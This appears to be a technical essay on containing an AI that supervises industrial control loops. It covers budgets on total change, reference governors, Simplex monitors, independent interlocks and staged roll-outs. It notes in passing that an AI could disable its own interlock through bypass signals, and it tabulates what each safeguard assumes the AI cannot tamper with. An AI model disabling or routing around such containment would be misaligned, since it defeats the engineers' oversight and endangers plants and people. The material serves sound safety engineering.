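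On 1 October 2025, Europe's main electricity market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly trading blocks. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the three months after the switch with the same months of 2024.

| Measure, October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 0.075 Hz too high | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
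| Time at least 0.075 Hz too low | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Hours in which the frequency strayed by more than 0.075 Hz at some point | 458 | 288 |

The grid had spent an unusually long time outside these limits in the three months just before the reform, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the difference. Quarter-hourly swings grew, as the arithmetic predicts, but hourly swings shrank by more. Giving the slow layer four times as many commands therefore made the fast layer's job easier, which counts against the view that a longer interval is safer in itself.

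### One supervisor over many loops

The January deviation happened because the plants moved together, and it could have happened even if each one had followed its schedule perfectly. The same thing can happen when one AI supervises many fast loops, even if each loop has its own limit on step size.

Suppose that 400 plants each move up or down by 10 megawatts. If they choose independently, most of the changes cancel. In general, if $\rho$ is the correlation between any two plants, the typical size of the total is

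$$10\,\sqrt{400 + 400 \times 399\,\rho}\ \text{ megawatts}.$$

| Correlation between plants | Typical total change | Effect on a grid that shifts 1 Hz per 27,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 MW | 0.007 Hz |
| 0.1 | 1,280 MW | 0.047 Hz |
| 1 | 4,000 MW | 0.148 Hz |

Even a weak correlation between plants makes the total more than six times larger, and perfect correlation makes it 20 times larger. Someone monitoring any one plant would see the same ordinary 10-megawatt adjustment in all three rows.

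A site with 200 of the heated tanks from earlier sections would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an AI raises all their setpoints at once, and each heater draws an extra 100 kilowatts for the first ten seconds, the site's power demand jumps by 20 megawatts. If the AI instead spreads the changes at random over its five-minute interval, an average of about seven heaters draw the extra power at any moment, adding about 0.7 megawatts. Each tank's gate would approve the change in both cases, because no gate monitors the site's total demand.

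Spreading commands out keeps a shared clock from synchronizing loops, but a shared cause can still do so. The European grid still has a marked dip at 22:00, which quarter-hourly trading barely affected. Böttcher and colleagues think the likely reason is that wind turbines slow down or stop then to comply with night-time noise rules. Traders also still place many orders that start and end on the hour, partly because some plants are expensive to start for only 15 minutes. A shared rule or cost can therefore coordinate plants that have different owners and no common supervisor.

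Plants supervised by the same AI model would share much more. Their copies of the model might have the same training, receive the same electricity price and weather forecast, and get the same update on the same day. Running a separate copy at each site doesn't make the decisions independent, since identical copies tend to respond to the same price in the same way. If the model has a flaw that appears above a certain price, it will appear at every site at once. Spreading the commands over five minutes would make the change more gradual, but all the sites would still end up at the wrong setpoint.

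Years of measurements of the grid's deviations show how much small coordinated steps can add up to on a very large system. An engineer who wants to contain an AI with many loops under it therefore needs a limit on the combined change, enforced where the total can be measured, such as at the site's power connection. The grid's deviations can be explained without any learned component, and they are not evidence that AI models would respond alike.

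## Which extra limits does containment need, and what do they cost?

Containment needs a limit on how far the AI can move the plant in total, based on how much reserve the actuators have left. It also needs an independent interlock in case that limit fails. Limits on the size and timing of each command help, but they don't cap the harm. The main drawback is lost performance, because every limit has to leave room for bad conditions that are usually absent.

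### Bounds, steps and budgets

The simplest limit is an absolute bound on the setpoint, such as the heated tank's cap of 95 °C. If the gate reduces any command above the cap to the cap itself, a nonsensical command for 9,500 °C changes the setpoint to 95 °C, the hottest allowed. Rejecting the command and keeping the old setpoint is usually safer.

A bound allows every value inside its range, even one the plant can't hold today, such as 75 °C in the tank with the heat-releasing reaction. Engineers could lower that tank's cap to 67.5 °C, the highest temperature it can hold when the cooling water is warm, but that cap would be too high once deposits in the cooling pipes weakened the cooling.

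A rate limit restricts the size of each change. Suppose the AI may move the setpoint by at most 1 K per five-minute decision. The heated tank overshoots by 20% of each step, so its overshoot falls from 7 K for the largest jump to 0.2 K. The limit also slows the return to a safer setpoint. Lowering the setpoint from 95 to 60 °C would take 35 decisions, or almost three hours, so the gate should allow larger steps in a direction that engineers know to be safe.

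A limit of 1 K per decision still permits 288 K of drift a day. The reacting tank goes from 60 °C to 70 °C, the highest temperature it can hold, in ten steps that each obey the limit.

A budget on total change closes this gap. In the reacting tank, the cooling valve is 60% open at 60 °C and has to open 4 percentage points further for each extra kelvin. Engineers might reserve 10 points for warmer cooling water and another 10 for the controller's own corrections. If the valve is now $v$ percent open, the AI may raise the setpoint by at most

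$$\Delta T_{\max} = \frac{100 - v - 10 - 10}{4}.$$

With the valve at 60%, the budget is 5 K. After five steps of 1 K, the valve is at 80% and the budget is zero. If deposits have already pushed the valve to 70% at 60 °C, the budget is only 2.5 K. A fixed budget of 5 K would let the AI raise this fouled tank to 65 °C, which would open the valve to 90%, and warmer water would then use up the valve's remaining travel.

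The deposits may also build up after the AI has raised the setpoint to 65 °C. The formula then gives −2.5 K, but a gate that only blocks increases would leave the tank at 65 °C. A fixed rule therefore has to lower the setpoint by 2.5 K without waiting for the AI.

A budget that resets every day is a slower rate limit, since 5 K a day adds up to 35 K a week. The budget has to depend on the remaining reserve, as it does here, or on the distance from a setpoint that a person has approved. Under either version, the AI could still raise and lower the setpoint by 1 K at alternate decisions, staying within its budget while moving the valve by 1,152 points a day, more than 11 times its full travel. A second budget, on total movement, limits the resulting wear on the valve.

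Containment should also require a minimum time between changes, because the formula for the reserve needs a reading taken after the fast loop has settled. When the setpoint is raised, the cooling valve first closes a little to let the tank warm up, so a reading taken too soon would show more reserve than there is. A minimum wait also prevents the failures caused by rapid switching and by steps that follow each other too quickly. But it doesn't protect against a single bad command, and it delays the AI's response when conditions change.

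### Moving as far as the prediction allows

A reference governor changes the AI's request instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) describes such governors as additions to a working control loop, so engineers don't have to redesign the fast controller. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) applies one to pressure in equipment that makes hydrogen.

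Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, set out the classical algorithm. If $v_{k-1}$ is the present setpoint and $r_k$ the AI's request, the governor considers setpoints on the line between them:

$$v(\kappa) = v_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - v_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

It then takes four steps:

1. It measures the state of the plant.
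2. It predicts the plant's response to holding $v(\kappa)$ constant, for different values of $\kappa$.
3. It compares each predicted response with the limits on the plant's outputs and actuators.
4. It applies the setpoint with the largest $\kappa$ that keeps within all the limits.

Suppose the AI in the heated-tank example requests a setpoint change from 60 to 95 °C. The governor grants 95% of the change and stops at 93.3 °C, the highest setpoint whose overshoot stays within the 100 °C limit. Five minutes later, the tank has settled and the remaining step of 1.7 K would overshoot by only 0.3 K, so the governor grants the rest, one decision later than requested.

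If no change is safe, the governor can keep the old setpoint, which it has already found safe to hold. That argument requires an accurate prediction, but *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that a governor can enforce its limits at all times despite errors, as long as the errors stay within known bounds. For the reacting tank, a governor designed for today's cooling water temperature would let the AI reach 70 °C, while one designed for the warmest water would stop it at 67.5 °C.

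The old setpoint may stop being safe if the prediction model changes. Suppose the governor has just raised the heated tank's setpoint from 60 to 93.3 °C when new data show that the overshoot is 40%, not 20%. If the setpoint stays at 93.3 °C, the tank would now peak at 106.7 °C, which breaks the limit. Moving the setpoint towards the AI's request of 95 °C would make the peak even higher. The tank needs a setpoint of 88.6 °C or lower, which isn't between 93.3 and 95 °C.

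Oveissi and Goel therefore let their governor search a range of setpoints. If none satisfies every limit, it picks one that keeps the predicted violation small. They simulated three systems, the largest with 100 states, using a model that the controller learned while it ran. The governor enforced the limits in these examples, but Oveissi and Goel do not prove that it always would.

A governor enforces only the limits that engineers give it. It would have let the language model in the distillation study choose the wrong purity, for example, if purity had not been among the limits.

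### Simulating a plan before using it

The forward-simulation gates in the studies of simulated plants missed harm that built up over several moves. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) tested a gate with a more capable fallback on a simulated nuclear reactor.

The reactor has to follow changes in electricity demand. As it does, a slow controller adds boron or water to the coolant to control how power is distributed between the top and bottom halves of the core. The difference in power between the halves must stay within 5% of its reference value. The reactor's fast part settles in less than a second and its slow part takes minutes to hours, so the separation parameter ε is at most 0.01.

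An optimiser can plan the next 30 minutes, but computing one plan takes up to a minute, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the optimiser. The gate simulates each network's plan for the full 30 minutes and applies the plan if it stays within the limit. Otherwise, the gate calls the optimiser.

The table compares two designs. One processes all the measurements together, and the other first processes the slow measurements, the fast measurements and the demand forecast separately. Each figure is an average over 20 trained networks. The optimiser could complete all of these 48-hour runs within the limit. Cost is the accumulated deviation from the reference, scaled so that the optimiser's cost is 1.

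| Conditions | Network design | Runs within the limit, no gate | Runs within the limit, with gate | Cost with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Together | 94.2% | 99.8% | 1.094 |
| Familiar | Separate | 97.4% | 99.9% | 1.053 |
| Unfamiliar | Together | 10.2% | 98.7% | 1.260 |
| Unfamiliar | Separate | 24.8% | 98.6% | 1.138 |

In the unfamiliar runs, the planned demand changed direction at short notice. Without the gate, both designs broke the limit in most of these runs, even though the timescales were as well separated as before. The gate made the designs almost equally safe, but one was still better. In familiar conditions, the gate rejected about 1.6% of the plans from each design, so counting rejections would not have shown which network was better.

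This gate, like the earlier ones, doesn't check that a safe plan will still exist when its forecast ends, which probably explains the runs that still failed. Slowness does help here, because the reactor can usually wait while the optimiser computes a replacement plan.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a monitor lets the AI control the plant only while a simple backup controller could still recover it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran in one virtual machine, and the monitor, the backup and the motor connection were in a second.

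Every two milliseconds, the pendulum's monitor calculates

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x,$$

where $x$ contains the angles and speeds, and the matrix $P$ describes a region from which the backup can restore balance. The value is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. At 1, the monitor hands control to the backup. It returns control to the network only below 0.1, so that the two don't alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network brought it closer to falling, and the backup restored its balance.

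The monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They sampled the edge of the region in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the backup failed, but sampling can't rule one out.

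The rover's monitor measured distances with a laser scanner. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but it finished the course because the monitor slowed it near the walls.

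Like a safety filter, a Simplex monitor has to run at the speed of the plant. The backup must also take over in time. In the reacting tank, a fully open valve can't bring the temperature down once it is above 70 °C, so a backup that controls only that valve would be useless above that temperature.

### An independent interlock

An interlock needs an action strong enough to stop the harm and enough time for the action to work. Suppose the reacting tank's interlock injects a chemical that stops the reaction within a minute. In the earlier runaway, the temperature took 37 seconds to rise from 90 to 100 °C but 95 seconds to rise from 80 to 100 °C. The interlock would therefore act in time if it triggered at 80 °C, but not at 90 °C. The lower threshold wouldn't restrict normal operation, because this tank can't run steadily above 70 °C.

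IEC 61511 is the main international standard for such shutdown systems in the process industry. In its *Discipline guidance*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognises it as relevant good practice. The safety consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast that clause 11.2.4 requires the shutdown system to be separate from the ordinary control system, but only as far as the shutdown system's safety depends on that separation. The two may share a sensor or valve if no failure of the control system can disable the shutdown.

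Control systems also routinely send bypass and reset signals to the shutdown system. An AI with access to the bypass could turn off the protection meant to contain it, so it should not be able to send either signal.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes arrangements ranging from completely separate control and shutdown equipment to a single controller that does both jobs. Separation makes it easier to change the control system without affecting the shutdown system, which is useful if a supplier keeps updating the AI. Integrated systems carry more cybersecurity risk, and the same people may design and maintain both parts. A company could avoid separation by certifying the whole control system as a safety system, but Kenexis points out that every setpoint change would then need formal approval. An AI that changes a setpoint every five minutes would need 288 approvals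 a day.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that an independent safety function largely turns the AI's errors into a reliability problem. A bad command causes a needless shutdown instead of an accident, so engineers don't have to prove that the AI itself is safe. Without such a function, engineers have to show that a monitor detects trouble in time, that the older controller can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable that controller.

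This argument works only if shutdowns remain rare. If the plant needs its interlock $D$ times a year, and the interlock fails with probability $p$ each time, accidents occur at a rate of about

$$D\,p$$

a year. An interlock with $p = 0.01$ that the plant needs once in ten years allows one accident in 1,000 years. If the AI's mistakes make the plant need it once a year, that becomes one in 100 years, although nobody has changed the interlock.

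ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, has a separate class for AI that isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs that function. This is level C in the report's example scheme for classifying AI by its use, which also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At level D, segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

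The difference matters for language models because they would probably fall into the scheme's third technology class, for which no known methods reduce the risk enough at level C. At level D, existing safety methods are sufficient, even if the AI keeps learning. A separate interlock may therefore not be enough to reach level D. The AI also needs limits that prevent it from triggering the interlock more often.

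Standards bodies are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The German project page for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

### Going back and rolling out slowly

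Returning to the last accepted setpoint is useful when the AI fails or a gate blocks it, but that setpoint may not be safe. It may be the latest step in a drift, as it was in the distillation column, or it may have been safe in winter but not with summer cooling water. A stored setpoint that engineers have checked for the worst conditions is a better fallback. The return to it should also pass through a governor, because dropping the heated tank's setpoint from 95 to 60 °C in one step would make the temperature undershoot to 53 °C, which could be a problem if the product thickens when cold.

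A staged roll-out limits how many units a faulty AI can affect before someone notices. Suppose a site with 200 tanks tries a new version on two of them for a week and sees no failures. By the same calculation as for the chemical plant's four-year record, after 14 tank-days without a failure the rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/14 per tank-day, or 43 failures a day across the site. A trial on 20 tanks for 30 days, also without a failure, lowers this to one a day. Staging is therefore good at finding common faults but not rare ones. It also misses faults that appear only in conditions the trial didn't include, such as a heatwave or a spike in the electricity price.

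### Mistakes and arbitrary commands

Some safeguards depend on the AI's mistakes being honest, while others work whatever it requests. Checking a random sample of commands helps only if mistakes are frequent and visible enough to find. A gate that relies on the AI's stated confidence works only if the AI can tell when it is wrong. To bound harm, engineers need limits that don't depend on the AI's intentions or competence.

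| Safeguard | What it assumes about the AI | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds and budgets | It can't change them | Correct readings of the reserve |
| Reference governor | It can't change the limits or the model | A model whose errors have known bounds |
| Simulation gate with a short forecast | It doesn't lead the plant, one safe-looking move at a time, to a state with no safe move | An accurate model |
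| Simplex | It can't interfere with the monitor | A backup that works from every permitted state |
| Interlock | It can't bypass the interlock and rarely triggers it | A fast and strong enough action |
| Staged roll-out | It behaves the same way during and after the trial | A trial that covers the important conditions |

*Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed supervisor can keep a robot's heated wires below their temperature limit whatever the main controller requests. The robot bends by heating these metal wires, which can overheat if something blocks its movement. At each step, the supervisor calculates the largest input that would close only part of the gap between a wire's temperature and its limit, and reduces only inputs above that maximum. More power always means a higher temperature, so smaller inputs are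 also safe. The proof requires a known linear model of the heating and wires that don't heat each other.

A limit that seems independent of the AI can easily depend on an assumption about it. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused too many false stops in a two-metre corridor. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could request at most 1 m/s. The simulated attack raised that maximum to 2 m/s. The rover didn't crash, but this part of the justification no longer applied.

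### What the limits cost

Limits on an AI's output can cancel the benefit of using it. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor may discard a command better than any a conventional controller would choose. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 similarly warns that an AI under overly simple limits can end up behaving like the limiter. Monitoring the state of the plant instead gives the AI more freedom but leaves the protection less time to work. In the reacting tank, the reserve of 20 valve points stops the AI at 65 °C, halfway to the 70 °C that the tank can hold on most days.

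Needless shutdowns can become frequent because the AI makes so many decisions. A gate that wrongly rejects one command in 1,000 does so about 105 times a year. This hardly matters if the plant keeps its old setpoint each time, but 105 shutdowns a year would be unacceptable. Each shutdown also leads to a start-up, which has its own dangers. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a start-up. A gate should therefore normally keep the plant running, and only the interlock should stop it.

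Isolation also restricts how the hardware can be used. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the rover's ports between the two virtual machines and reserve two processor cores for the safe one. Both machines still share a chip, so a hardware fault could stop the network and its backup together.

A model shared by the AI and its gate is more dangerous than shared hardware, because it can fail without visible signs. Suppose 1% of the AI's commands are bad and the gate misses 1% of those. If the errors are independent, about ten bad commands a year get through. If a tenth of the bad commands come from errors in the shared model, the gate misses all of those, and the total rises to about 115. Improving the gate's software wouldn't help much, since most of the missed commands come from errors in the model. Giving the gate a separate model, built by different people from different data, would catch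 some of them. An interlock with its own thermometer doesn't need a model of the plant while it runs, although engineers still need one to set its threshold.
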